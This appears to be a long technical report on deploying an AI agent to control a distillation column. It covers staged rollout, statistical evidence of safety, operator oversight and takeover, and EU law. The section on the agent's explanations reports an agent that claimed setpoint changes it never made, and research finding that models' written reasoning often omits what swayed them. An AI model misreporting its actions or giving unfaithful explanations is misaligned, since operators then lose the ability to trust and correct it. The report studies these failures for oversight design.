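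Running the agent for longer in shadow mode doesn't help, but engineers can use the time to check the simulator. They give it the operator's actual steam flow and compare the impurity it predicts with the next measurement. *BALLAST* (2026), a proposed security system that keeps changing a plant's configuration to make it harder to attack, includes a similar check. It would spend 14 days in shadow mode, and could move on only after its plant model's error had stayed below a set limit for seven days in a row. On the column, this check would cover only the flows that operators use. If they always stay between 9.8 and 10.4 tonnes, the check can't show how accurate the simulator is at 9.

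### Why a high approval rate proves little

In advisory mode, operators carry out the proposals they agree with, so engineers can now see how the column responds to those proposals. The response to rejected proposals remains unknown, and operators may accept advice mainly when the plant is running steadily.

Some plants may do well to stop at this stage. Evonik's operators still make the final decision, and the company reports using about 6% less steam for the same output in the first applications. If most of the saving comes from knowing the best steam flow, letting software set the flow may add little.

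In approval mode, the share of proposals that operators approve is a poor measure of the agent's quality or the operators' care, because it barely changes with either. Suppose 1% of the agent's proposals are bad, and operators approve 99% of the good ones. If they catch every bad proposal, the approval rate is 98.0%. If they let six in ten bad proposals through, it rises to 98.6%. If the agent made no bad proposals, the rate would be 99%.

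The approval rate also depends on how often the right decision is to do nothing. If operators leave the steam alone in nine out of ten half-hour periods, a program that always proposed "no change" would get about 90% approval.

Operators may also approve an agent because it behaves as they would. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (Gu, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes learned controllers that the American company Liveline has run on car-parts lines since 2023. Half of a new controller's score depends on a penalty for departing from the settings that operators have used. In a six-month trial at one plant without this penalty, operators overrode 23% of the controllers, although all had met the technical thresholds. The trial covered only 15 controllers, so this means three or four. The penalty is a sensible way to win acceptance, but it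 also makes acceptance weaker evidence of quality, and it could exclude a controller whose settings are better than the operators' own.

Engineers can test how well operators review the agent's proposals by adding some that are deliberately wrong. The gateway blocks these even if an operator approves them. If operators approve 12 of 20 wrong proposals, their other approvals are weak evidence that the agent's proposals are sound. Operators should know that the test is under way, but not which proposals are wrong. Engineers can also have operators write down their own choice before they see the agent's, then study the cases where the two differ.

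### How much a clean record proves

Once the agent acts alone, the plant can count its dangerous commands, those that would trigger the safety instrumented system (SIS). A 90-day trial should produce about 22 ordinary errors, enough to estimate the true rate of such errors at roughly 0.3% to 0.8%. Dangerous commands should be so rare that a trial contains none, and the plant then has to work out what a count of zero shows about their true rate.

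If each decision independently has a probability p of being dangerous, the chance of n clean decisions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3/n

With any higher rate, a clean run of that length would happen less than one time in 20. For the column, this gives:

| Clean decisions | Time | Dangerous commands a year, upper bound |
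|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Three weeks | 53 |
| 4,320 | 90 days | 12 |
| 17,520 | One year | 3 |
| 52,560 | Three years | 1 |

Three weeks without a dangerous command can't rule out a rate of 53 a year, though the agent may never send one. The layer of protection analysis (LOPA) assumed 0.3 a year, about 175 times lower. With one failure in n decisions, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/n, so showing fewer than one failure a year would take 4.7 years, instead of three with no failures.

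*BALLAST* has an unusually precise criterion that illustrates the problem. After shadow mode, the agent would run for 14 days with twice its normal safety margin and at half its normal frequency, and any violation of its limits would return the plant to a fixed configuration. It could move to full operation after 5,000 changes without a violation. By the same formula, the violation rate could still be as high as 0.06% per change. With a change every ten minutes in full operation, that is up to 32 violations a year, and the agent would by then be using its smaller, normal safety margin.

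The formula assumes that decisions are independent, and on one column they aren't. The feed, the weather and the deposits in the condenser are much the same at 14:30 as at 14:00, so an agent that was right at 14:00 will probably be right again, and a mistake may repeat all day. If conditions change about once a day, three weeks contain 21 trials instead of 1,000. The upper bound becomes 52 bad days a year, each with up to 48 bad decisions.

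Some conditions last for months, so a trial in June won't show how the agent handles frost, however many decisions it makes. A fault that occurs once a year has only about a 6% chance of occurring in any given three weeks.

### Getting evidence faster

Engineers can produce faults in a simulator far more often than they occur in a plant. Suppose the agent handles 3,000 simulated cooling failures without a dangerous response, so the upper bound on the chance of one is 0.1% per cooling failure. If the column loses cooling twice a year, these failures would lead to at most 0.002 dangerous commands a year. Observing 3,000 cooling failures on the live column would take 1,500 years. The simulated result is only as reliable as the simulator, and the failures have to differ in realistic ways, because if the agent always gives the same answer to the same input, repeating one failure 3,000 times counts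 as a single trial.

Tests aimed at rare conditions save time too. Suppose the hazard analysis shows that the agent's commands can be dangerous only when the condenser is clogged, which is 1% of the time. The plant could then show that there will be fewer than one dangerous command a year by testing 526 decisions with a clogged condenser, instead of 52,560 across all conditions, and finding no dangerous commands. Most of the 526 would come from the simulator. A few could come from the real column, on a day when engineers reduce the cooling slightly with extra staff present.

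Limits that make failures harmless are the most useful, because the plant then needs much less evidence to go ahead. If engineers can show that no permitted command could raise the pressure dangerously, a bad command might cost at most €500 in spoiled product. At that price, 53 extra errors a year would cost about €26,000, less than half the €61,320 that the agent should earn. Three clean weeks could then be enough, but they would be far too few if the same errors could release flammable vapour.

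### A fair comparison with the operators

Comparing the months before and after the handover is an unreliable way to test an agent, because changes in weather, feed or product can also reduce steam use. An agent that starts in April, for example, may seem to save steam only because the weather is getting warmer.

Alternating between the agent and the operators at random is fairer. For each pair of neighbouring days, a coin toss decides which day the agent gets. A fixed pattern is riskier because it can coincide with something else, such as a product the plant always makes on Mondays. Engineers should ignore data from the first few hours after each switch, while the column is still responding to the earlier settings.

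This takes patience. The agent's expected gain is €3.50 per decision, or €168 a day, while the column uses about €7,200 of steam a day. Suppose the daily result varies by €400 (one standard deviation) for reasons unrelated to the agent. For a four-in-five chance of detecting the gain with the usual 5% significance test, the number of days needed for each side is:

2 × (2.8 × €400 ÷ €168)² ≈ 89

The whole comparison would last about six months. If adjusting the results for feed, product and weather halves the variation, engineers need only about 23 days for each side.

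A cement plant at Mokrá in the Czech Republic ran a simpler version of this test. According to the University of Cambridge's *Heidelberg Materials integrates Carbon Re’s AI*, the plant ran its kiln for one month with the AI and one month without. The kiln used 2.2% less heat with the AI, after allowing for differences in fuel and raw material. The plant already had advanced process control, so the test measured what the AI added to that. But with only one month of each, an unusual month could account for some of the difference.

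The choice of baseline can change the result as much as the agent does. Gu and colleagues measured stability with a standard index of how well output stays within its limits. They report that their controllers kept production 28% to 45% more stable than no control, and 10% to 25% more stable than a well-tuned conventional controller. A plant that already has such a conventional controller should expect the smaller gain.

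Days on which operators switch the agent off should still count as agent days. Otherwise, the agent's results leave out the hardest conditions. ABB's *Nippon Steel cement plant reports energy and quality improvements* states that a kiln's advanced controller ran automatically more than 90% of the time after the first phase of commissioning. Readers need to know what was happening the rest of the time to interpret such a figure.

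Operators may also learn from the agent. At Big West Oil, a refinery in Utah, operators had been changing settings in steps and then waiting for a sample. They noticed that an AI controller instead made small adjustments to several settings at once. The refining magazine PTQ (2025) reports that this approach spread to control desks that didn't yet have the AI. In a trial comparing the agent with operators, such learning would improve the operators' results and make the agent look less useful, even though the plant had gained.

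### Rollouts at working plants

Big West began with a column that separates light hydrocarbons from petrol. The team chose it partly because operators could easily understand the controller's moves, according to a PTQ article by employees of the refinery and its AI supplier, Imubit. Senior operators checked the model's predictions before the controller went live. Operation improved within a day or two, and the column's throughput rose by 2%.

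The refinery then applied the method to a unit that sets the flash point of diesel, the temperature at which its vapour can catch fire. Operators had kept the flash point 3 to 6°C above the legal or commercial minimum to be safe. With steadier control, they gradually lowered the target and removed 2 to 3°C of the excess. Gradual changes like this are a good way to extend a controller's authority because each step is small and reversible. The refinery plans to add more units, but the article does not give the length of each stage or the results that would have stopped the rollout.

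The petrochemical company Borouge has moved more cautiously than the publicity suggests. *Honeywell and Borouge Launch AI-Powered Autonomous Petrochemical Operations in UAE* (2025) announced a proof of concept in June 2025. A year later, Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) quoted a Honeywell executive as saying that the company's system "brings autonomous control rooms into production". The same article reports that Borouge had completed a live demonstration and would continue demonstrating the technology and assessing where else to use it.

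ENEOS, a Japanese oil company, took longer still at its Kawasaki refinery, in a project separate from the one at Yokkaichi. It began developing AI for plant operation with Preferred Networks in 2018. The system began running a butadiene unit continuously in January 2023 (ENEOS, 2023) and a crude oil distillation unit a year later (ENEOS, 2024). The distillation unit has 24 main variables to control and 930 sensors to monitor, according to ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Yokogawa also extended its controllers at Fadhili in three phases.

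None of these companies describes a failed rollout, but smaller setbacks are on record. In an early deployment described by Gu and colleagues, the learned controller chose settings beyond what operators were comfortable with, and conventional control took over. At Fermilab, an American particle accelerator laboratory, some automation has remained at an early stage. Miceli, Gottschalk and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex*, rate most of it at level 1 or below on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 4. Level 2 systems, which optimise the beam as they run, have mostly stayed in development under expert supervision.

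Companies with working systems publish almost no criteria, so the clearest ones come from *BALLAST*, which is only a proposal. A buyer should ask a vendor what result would have stopped an earlier rollout, and how often a plant has had to take authority back from the agent.

Success on one unit is also weak evidence that an agent will work on the next. Rosenthal argues that the design tested on a simulated distillation column could work wherever a plant has a simulator, a list of limits and a way to change setpoints. But each process would need new tests of how those limits affect the agent. If the hypothetical plant adds a second column, it can reuse the software and the test plan, but it needs a new hazard analysis and a new period in shadow mode. The two agents might also compete for the same cooling water, which a test of either column alone would miss.

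### Watching for drift and dropping back

After the handover, the column slowly becomes different from the one on which engineers tested the agent. They can detect some of this drift by comparing recent measurements with those in the training data. Liveline's software does so every week, using a standard statistical test and the population stability index (PSI):

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share), summed over all categories

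Suppose the column's feed was 20% light, 60% normal and 20% heavy during training, and is now 10% light, 50% normal and 40% heavy. The index is about 0.23. Analysts often treat anything above 0.2 as a substantial change, so engineers should check how well the agent handles heavy feed.

This index won't detect every kind of drift. Fouled trays, for instance, don't change the feed, so the index won't show them. Engineers therefore also need to compare the simulator's predicted impurity with the measured impurity. A lasting gap means that the column, the analyser or the feed has changed in a way that the simulator doesn't include.

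The plant should decide in advance what will move the agent back from autonomous to approval mode, because managers will find it harder to agree once the savings are at stake. One dangerous command should be enough. For ordinary errors, the plant can set a threshold, such as six in one week. At the expected error rate of 0.5%, the agent would make about 1.7 errors a week on the column and would reach the threshold by chance only about once in two and a half years. If the error rate tripled, it would reach the threshold in about two weeks out of five. Errors caused by the same problem tend to come together, so false alarms will be somewhat more common than these figures suggest, but a few days in approval mode do little harm.

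The agent should regain its authority only after engineers have found the cause and repeated the relevant tests. In the German research factory, by contrast, the learned controller automatically took over again whenever the temperature returned to its permitted range.

Engineers also have to rehearse the fallback. In Liveline's system, a conventional controller runs continuously alongside the learned one and takes over if the learned one stops or outputs a value outside its range, or if an operator overrules it. Gu and colleagues report that production continued without interruption each time. Engineers at the hypothetical plant could switch off its agent once a month, at different times of day and with different feeds. By the 3/n rule, thirty successful rehearsals would still leave a possible failure rate of 10%. Thirty rehearsals would take two and a half years if held monthly, or seven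 months if held weekly. Operators also need to practise taking over, because they are the fallback for some faults.

### Retesting after a change

The plant should keep using the version it has tested until a new one has passed, and it may also have a legal duty to review the change. How far back the tests must go depends on what has changed:

| Change | Where testing restarts |
|---|---|
| New language model, prompt or tool, or a retrained learned controller | Replay of past data, including every earlier mistake |
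| New condenser, trays or analyser | Hazard analysis and an updated simulator, then simulated faults |
| New product or feed | Simulation, then shadow mode with the new material |
| Wider operating envelope | Hazard analysis, simulation at the new limits, then approval mode for the added range |

Replay is especially useful for testing an update because engineers can give the old and new versions the same inputs and compare their decisions. If the two versions disagree on 1% of a year's 17,520 decisions, engineers have 175 cases to study. Smaller changes can also be tested before deployment. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) describes a framework for machines that process long rolls of material, in which every change that a language model proposes must pass a simulation before it is deployed.

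Retraining doesn't always produce a better controller. Liveline retrains each product's models about three times a quarter, usually because equipment or the process has changed, and 22% of the new models fail their tests. A new model replaces the current one only if it performs better and meets fixed minimum standards. The minimum standards matter because, after a period of drift, the current model may be easy to outperform.

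At that pace, the column would get about 30 new models in the three years needed to show fewer than one dangerous command a year, so no single model would run for long enough to be tested this way. Three years without a dangerous command would mainly be evidence about the retraining tests, the gateway and the fallback, which is another reason to put more effort into those than into proving that one model is reliable.

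A vendor that hosts a language model may withdraw the old version before the plant has finished testing the new one. The contract should guarantee enough notice for a full set of tests, which could take many months under the plan above. If the vendor withdraws the old version sooner, the column should go back to conventional control until the new one has passed the tests.

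## Supervising the agent and keeping operators able to take over

A fallback that hands control of the column back to an operator works only if the operator is ready to take over. Once the agent sets the steam by itself, operators have to watch it, deal with the cases it can't or isn't allowed to handle, and take over when it fails. This may take a few minutes on an ordinary shift, but on a bad one it can require more knowledge of the column than setting the steam by hand did.

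### Why automation makes the remaining work harder

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why relying on operators to supervise automation and take over from it tends to go wrong. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about process plants. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators the tasks nobody knows how to automate. These tasks are often the hardest, and operators no longer do the routine work that used to prepare them.

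Operators' manual skill fades first. An experienced operator adjusts a process with a few well-timed moves, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it swing above and below the target. An operator who has only monitored the process for a long time may have become inexperienced again. Operators also take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has just been called to the column by an alarm doesn't have that time.

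Operators also develop their knowledge of how the process behaves by using it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had learned by controlling the process by hand, and that their successors could not be expected to have the same skills. The first operators to supervise the column agent will have spent years setting the steam, but those who join after the handover will not have had that practice.

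Monitoring is also difficult, because even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Having them write down the readings doesn't solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Plants therefore need automatic alarms to catch rare faults, and somebody still has to notice when the alarms have failed.

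### Experiments on monitoring and takeover

Later experiments support much of this. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* describes Onnasch and colleagues' meta-analysis of earlier studies. As automation did more of a task, people's workload fell and routine performance improved, but they understood the situation less well and did worse when they had to take over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. It implies that operators will find it harder to take over from an agent in autonomous mode than from one that only gives advice.

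In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of help in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. They divided 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, into four equal groups. The first group had a basic alarm system, the second had alarms sorted by priority, the third also had procedures on screen, and the fourth had all of this plus an AI assistant. The assistant detected faults early, described their likely consequences and listed the steps to recover.

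Each participant dealt with three faults. Two affected the pressure in a storage tank. The third, a cooling fault, set off a flood of alarms, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes.

People with the assistant reacted and recovered faster in the two tank faults and triggered fewer alarms. During the alarm flood, they differed significantly from the group without it only in acknowledging more alarms. The two groups' error rates did not differ significantly in any of the three cases. Sorting the alarms by priority, a much simpler measure, significantly reduced errors in the flood.

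The analysis included just over 20 people per group, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on errors. The participants also controlled the plant themselves throughout, so the results don't show how people take over after months of watching an agent. Still, a plant that relies on AI advice to get its operators through an emergency should first make sure its alarms are in order.

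### Operators also make mistakes

Supporters of agents can reply that even well-practised operators make mistakes and get tired. HEART, a method that safety analysts have used since the 1980s, gives typical error rates of about 0.3% when somebody follows a procedure to change a system's state, with some checking, and 9% for a fairly simple task done quickly or with little attention. At those rates, a careful operator would make 53 errors over the column's 17,520 decisions a year and a distracted one 1,577, compared with 88 for the agent at its assumed error rate of 0.5%. HEART's rates are generic and don't come from distillation columns, but they make it plausible that an agent could match a busy operator at routine work.

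Fatigue adds to the problem. Folkard and Tucker (2003) combined studies of shift work and found that the risk of accidents and injuries was about 30% higher on night shifts than on morning shifts. An agent isn't more error-prone at night unless the plant behaves differently then.

These points are good reasons to delegate routine decisions, but operators still lose practice. Suppose an operator who runs the column responds correctly to 95% of cooling failures, and one who only supervises it responds correctly to 80%. With two cooling failures a year, the handover adds 0.3 failed responses a year. For the column to be as safe as before, the agent would have to prevent at least that many equally dangerous errors in routine operation. The plant therefore has to compare operators working alone with an agent backed by operators who are out of practice, rather than just comparing an agent's error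 rate with an operator's.

### Sixteen proposals an hour

Keeping a person in the decision through approval mode looks like a way to preserve that practice. But suppose one operator supervises eight agents, and each proposes two changes an hour. At three minutes' review for each change, the work takes:

8 × 2 × 3 = 48 minutes of every hour

If all eight agents make their proposals on the hour and half hour, the operator finishes the last review 24 minutes later, when the readings behind it are nearly out of date. A single alarm that takes 20 minutes to deal with uses up all the spare time the operator has in an hour and 40 minutes. With ten agents, the operator would have no spare time at all. Under the alarm-management standard ISA-18.2, about six alarms an hour is acceptable for one operator and about twelve is the most they can manage, and the agents' 16 proposals an hour would come on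 top of the alarms.

Bainbridge cites an experiment in which a computer aid made overall performance worse. The operators made the decisions themselves anyway, so checking the computer only added to their workload.

A plant can reduce the load in several ways. The figures below assume that one change in ten has serious consequences, reviewers check one in 20 routine changes afterwards, and a glance at a pending change takes 20 seconds.

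| Scheme | Operator's time per hour | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every change | 48 minutes | The operator skims, or neglects the rest of the plant |
| Approve only high-consequence changes | About 5 minutes | A dangerous change counts as routine |
| Sample changes afterwards | About 2 minutes | The harm has already happened |
| Timed veto: a change takes effect after five minutes unless the operator blocks it | About 5 minutes | Changes go through unseen when the operator is busy |

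An operator who must approve every change can save 40 minutes an hour by cutting each review to 30 seconds, and the approval rate would stay almost the same.

Requiring approval only for serious changes works if those changes can be identified. Official advice is to let people, not the agent, decide which changes count as serious, but fixed rules can still miss changes that are dangerous only in combination, such as reducing cooling water while increasing steam.

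Reviewing a sample of the agent's changes is a good way to find repeated mistakes, but it prevents few individual ones. If 1% of changes are bad and a reviewer checks one in 20, the reviewer will check a bad change about once every 2,000 changes, or every five days at 400 changes a day. By then, about 20 bad changes will have taken effect.

A timed veto is weakest during alarms, when the plant most needs protection. In a 20-minute alarm, about five changes would come up for review, and some or all would take effect unread. The gateway could hold all changes while an important alarm is active, but the plant must then be able to run without them. For these eight agents, it would be sensible to require approval for serious changes, allow small reversible ones within the operating envelope, and review a sample of the small ones afterwards. These reviews would take about seven minutes an hour.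 A timed veto could be useful for slow decisions, such as tomorrow's production order.

The design of the approval screen also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions that carried an AI label when doing so took extra effort. If an operator can approve a change with one click but has to type a reason to reject it, more bad changes will probably get through.

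Experienced operators may do better than those participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias, or overreliance on automated advice, with four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that matched their work, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. Among the nine, the studies that combined experts with realistic tasks found much weaker bias. This is encouraging for plants, but it doesn't show how careful experts will be after reviewing fifteen proposals in an hour.

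### What the operator's screen must show

An operator who has been busy elsewhere needs to understand what the agent is doing within a few seconds. For the column, the screen might show:

| Item | Example at 14:10 |
|---|---|
| Mode and goal | Autonomous; lowest steam flow that keeps impurity below 1% |
| Last action | 14:00, steam raised from 10 to 10.3 tonnes an hour; flow meter reads 10.3 |
| Next action | 14:30; no change expected |
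| Distance from the envelope | 1.7 tonnes below the ceiling; pressure 0.6 bar below its limit |
| Quality of the data | Analyser reading 4 minutes old |
| Switching off | One button; the conventional controller then holds 10.3 tonnes |

The takeover button should be physical or work through software that doesn't depend on the agent, and the operator should be able to see what pressing it will do. The agent's next action, as shown on the screen, is only a forecast and has to be labeled as one.

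A screen that shows only current values can hide a slow failure. Bainbridge warns that automatic control can "camouflage" a fault by compensating for it until it is too late to control. On the column, deposits on the trays might gradually double the impurity at any given steam flow. The agent would keep the impurity at 0.8% by raising the steam from 10 to 11 tonnes over several weeks, so the product would look fine. A graph of steam use over those weeks, adjusted for changes in the feed, would reveal the problem. An automatic alarm on that trend would be better, since operators may not look at the graph.

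Extra warnings also have a drawback. CISA and its partners point out that false alarms from AI distract operators and can lead them into further errors. Operators who are used to a rich computer display may struggle if it disappears in an emergency. Bainbridge therefore supports a suggestion to wire the main process readings directly to dedicated displays and use software for the detail.

### Whether the agent's explanation helps

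The screen can also show a language-model agent's reason for each action, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, right or wrong. Teams were no more accurate with the explanations than when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

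According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance on AI when checking its output is easy compared with solving the problem alone. An operator who reads "Steam up 0.3 tonnes because measured impurity is 0.97%" can compare the impurity figure with the analyser, whereas "Adjusting separation to reflect changing feed conditions" sounds informed but gives them nothing to check.

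The explanation may also be untrue. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, slipped hints into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, and the test didn't involve plant decisions. But in Joo and Kim's live runs, an agent reported five setpoint changes it had never made, so false accounts occur on real equipment too.

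The screen should therefore take the facts about each action from the gateway's log and live readings, and label the model's explanation as a comment. For serious changes, operators could also write down their own choice before seeing the agent's. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that this reduces over-reliance. Operators would have time to do this once or twice an hour, but not 16 times.

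### Drills, manual running and staffing

Bainbridge suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. Manual control would be cheap on the column. The agent's expected gain is €3.50 per decision, or €7 an hour. One hour of manual running in each of three daily shifts would cost €7,665 a year, about an eighth of the €61,320 the agent should earn. Four hours once a week would cost €1,456 a year, but with five crews, each would get a turn about every five weeks. The plant could use some of these sessions as its fallback rehearsals.

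An hour of manual control on a calm afternoon keeps an operator familiar with the column but doesn't prepare them for a cooling failure, and nobody should cause one just for practice. Bainbridge writes that a simple simulator can teach how the process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Neither can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so training should also cover general strategies, such as stabilising the column before looking for the cause. Written procedures can't replace this training, since Bainbridge observes that plants train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to think for themselves when the instructions don't cover a situation.

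The better the agent works, the more of this training the plant needs, because operators get less practice from real faults. If operators have to take over from the agent four times a year and five crews share the work, at least one crew will go the whole year without a takeover. Managers may be tempted to cut training at that point because the column seems to be running itself.

Plants may also cut too many staff. Operators at Yokkaichi used to adjust their column's valves about every 15 minutes. If eight such columns lost their agents at once, perhaps because of a network fault or a bad update, they would need 32 adjustments an hour. At three minutes each, that is 96 minutes of work an hour, which would take two operators. A plant that had reduced its crew to one would have to slow down or stop some of the columns. It should decide beforehand which ones, and work out how quickly it can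 call in extra people.

### How many plants could run by hand

In November 2026, the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, reported that only 15% of respondents to the SANS Institute's 2026 survey of industrial security could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. The IT Nerd (2026) repeated the figure in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, published the survey report, by Jason Christopher, on 10 November, according to Hinton (2026) in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*.

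*CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey that asked 696 people whether their critical processes could keep up safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours without central control from a DCS or a similar system. Fifteen percent said they were fully capable, 34% said partially, and 40% didn't know. The 15% includes only those who were confident they could do it, so some of the other 85% may be able to as well.

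Some of the uncertainty may come from who answered. Zorz describes the respondents as the people who would run the manual controls, but Hinton calls them security professionals. Christopher (2025) reports in *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* that the most common roles in the previous year's survey were security analysts, managers and architects. A security analyst may not know what the operators can do. Seven vendors sponsored the 2026 survey, and several sell tools for monitoring industrial networks.

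The question also describes a worse situation than losing an agent. If the column's agent stops, the DCS still holds the steam flow and displays the readings, and the operator only has to choose setpoints. The 15% is therefore a poor estimate of how many plants could manage without their agents. It is more relevant to a cyberattack that disables both the agent and the DCS, because operators would then need the skills the agent has replaced and some that the DCS replaced decades ago.

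Only 29% of organisations test their resilience plans at least once a year, and 16% have never formally tested them. Leaders said plant managers and frontline operators have to attend 58% of their exercises, compared with 83% for office IT security staff. Sixty-eight percent of respondents said losing one or two key people would delay their response or put it at severe risk. In the 2025 survey, organisations that included frontline technicians in exercises were nearly 1.7 times as likely to report strong readiness. Better-prepared organisations may be more likely to invite technicians in the first place, but it still makes sense to include the people who would have to run the plant.

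### What changes for the workers

Bainbridge describes supervising an automated plant without the skill to take over as one of the worst kinds of job, because it is very boring but carries great responsibility. At one plant, managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. Skill also gives workers status, and some whose jobs had shrunk to monitoring insisted on high pay as their last sign of status. Bainbridge cites early research linking varied work, a good interface and a controllable process to a stronger feeling of achievement. Regularly running the plant manually could therefore improve the job as well as preserve skills.

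Responsibility is harder to assign. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* describes research linking the feeling of controlling events to the feeling of being responsible for them. Automation can weaken that control, yet the operator's name will still be in the log. If a timed veto expires during an alarm and the agent's change spoils a batch, the record may show that the operator "did not object", although they had no time to review the change. A fair rule would hold operators responsible only for decisions they had the time, information and authority to change. The managers and engineers who set the agent's goal and envelope should answer for the rest.

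Operators also need to know that they may switch the agent off without asking. At Yokkaichi, they could stop the controller at any time, but some still called to check. If managers question every takeover because it costs money, operators will learn to wait longer than they should.

The plant will also collect more data about its staff. Amazu and colleagues looked for signs that an operator was about to make a mistake in ordinary control-system records, such as response times and the number of alarms acknowledged. This could let a supervisor send help in time, without anyone having to wear a sensor. But the same records could be used to rank or discipline operators, which would discourage them from overruling the agent.

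Workers can negotiate over such matters before a plant installs the agent. In Germany, elected works councils have a legal right to co-determine the introduction of technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Since 2021, they have also been entitled to bring in an expert when they have to assess AI. Plants also have practical reasons to consult operators. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026) combines a review of 60 papers with interviews and finds that researchers' ideas of trust, oversight and control differ systematically from what people in industry experience.

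An agreement for the column could guarantee paid time for simulator training and manual running, base the minimum crew size on what the fallback requires, and protect anyone who switches the agent off in good faith. It could let engineers use individual records for training but not for discipline. It should also cover what happens to jobs if the agent works well, since operators who expect it to replace them have little reason to point out its mistakes or teach it what they know.

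## Meeting legal duties and safety standards

A plant that lets an agent act has to follow laws on workplace safety, machinery and AI, as well as any agreement with its workers. Few of these laws mention agents, so the plant has to work out how rules written for machines, chemical processes and software apply to its agent.

These rules also differ in how binding they are. A law binds the plant or its suppliers. A standard is a technical document that experts agree on through a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the IEC. It binds a company only if a law, permit or contract requires it, but following it is often the easiest way to show that a design is safe. The main standards here are IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 for safety systems and ISO 10218 for robots. Advice is not binding, although after an accident a court may ask why a plant ignored it.

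*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the EU's Machinery Regulation, governs the design of machines. The EU's AI Act of 2024 governs AI systems, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the Act's dates and its treatment of machinery in July 2026. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, determines who has to compensate people injured by defective products. American plants that handle dangerous chemicals have to follow *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), a rule from OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency.

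| Rule | Force | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Binding EU law | Applies from 20 January 2027; the 2006 Machinery Directive applies until then |
| AI Act | Binding EU law | Duty to support staff's AI literacy applies now; high-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Product Liability Directive | Binding through national law | Covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026 |
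| Seveso III Directive, on major-accident hazards | Binding through national law | In force |
| OSHA's process safety rule | Binding US law | In force |
| IEC 61508, IEC 61511, ISO 10218:2025 | Standards | Published |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, on AI and functional safety | Advice, in the form of a technical report | Published in 2024 |
| Government guidance on securing AI in plants | Advice | Published in 2025 and 2026 |

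### Machines under EU law

The Machinery Regulation covers assemblies that have a drive system and at least one moving part, such as a robot cell, a packaging line or a pump. The manufacturer assesses the risks, designs the machine to meet a list of safety requirements, and declares that it complies. For most machines, no outside body has to check this.

A safety component that has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning" and ensures a safety function must undergo assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a member state. If such a system is built into a machine, the notified body assesses only that system. A camera that learns to recognise people and stops a robot when somebody comes close could need this assessment. An agent that only chooses the order of the robot's jobs would not, because it doesn't ensure a safety function.

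The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term might cover only systems that keep learning in use, or also a frozen model whose behaviour came from training. The narrower reading seems more natural, because the Regulation elsewhere requires manufacturers to assess the hazards of a machine's "intended evolution". But a manufacturer may gain little by relying on it, because a frozen model that ensures a safety function could still count as a safety logic unit. Manufacturers may assess these units themselves only if they follow official standards covering all the relevant requirements. Without such standards for machine learning, the manufacturer would need a notified body to do the assessment anyway.

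Other requirements apply to autonomous machines whether or not AI performs a safety function. A control system with self-evolving behaviour must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space, so the law in effect requires an operating envelope. People must be able to correct the machine at all times. Where relevant, the machine must also tell operators what it is going to do and why. Designers must avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, so they can't rely on an operator watching the agent all day.

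A plant that changes a machine it has bought can legally become its manufacturer. This happens if the change, which may be purely digital, is a "substantial modification". To qualify, the change must be one the original manufacturer did not foresee, must create a new hazard or increase a risk, and must require certain new protective measures, such as a guard or protective device that involves changing the safety control system.

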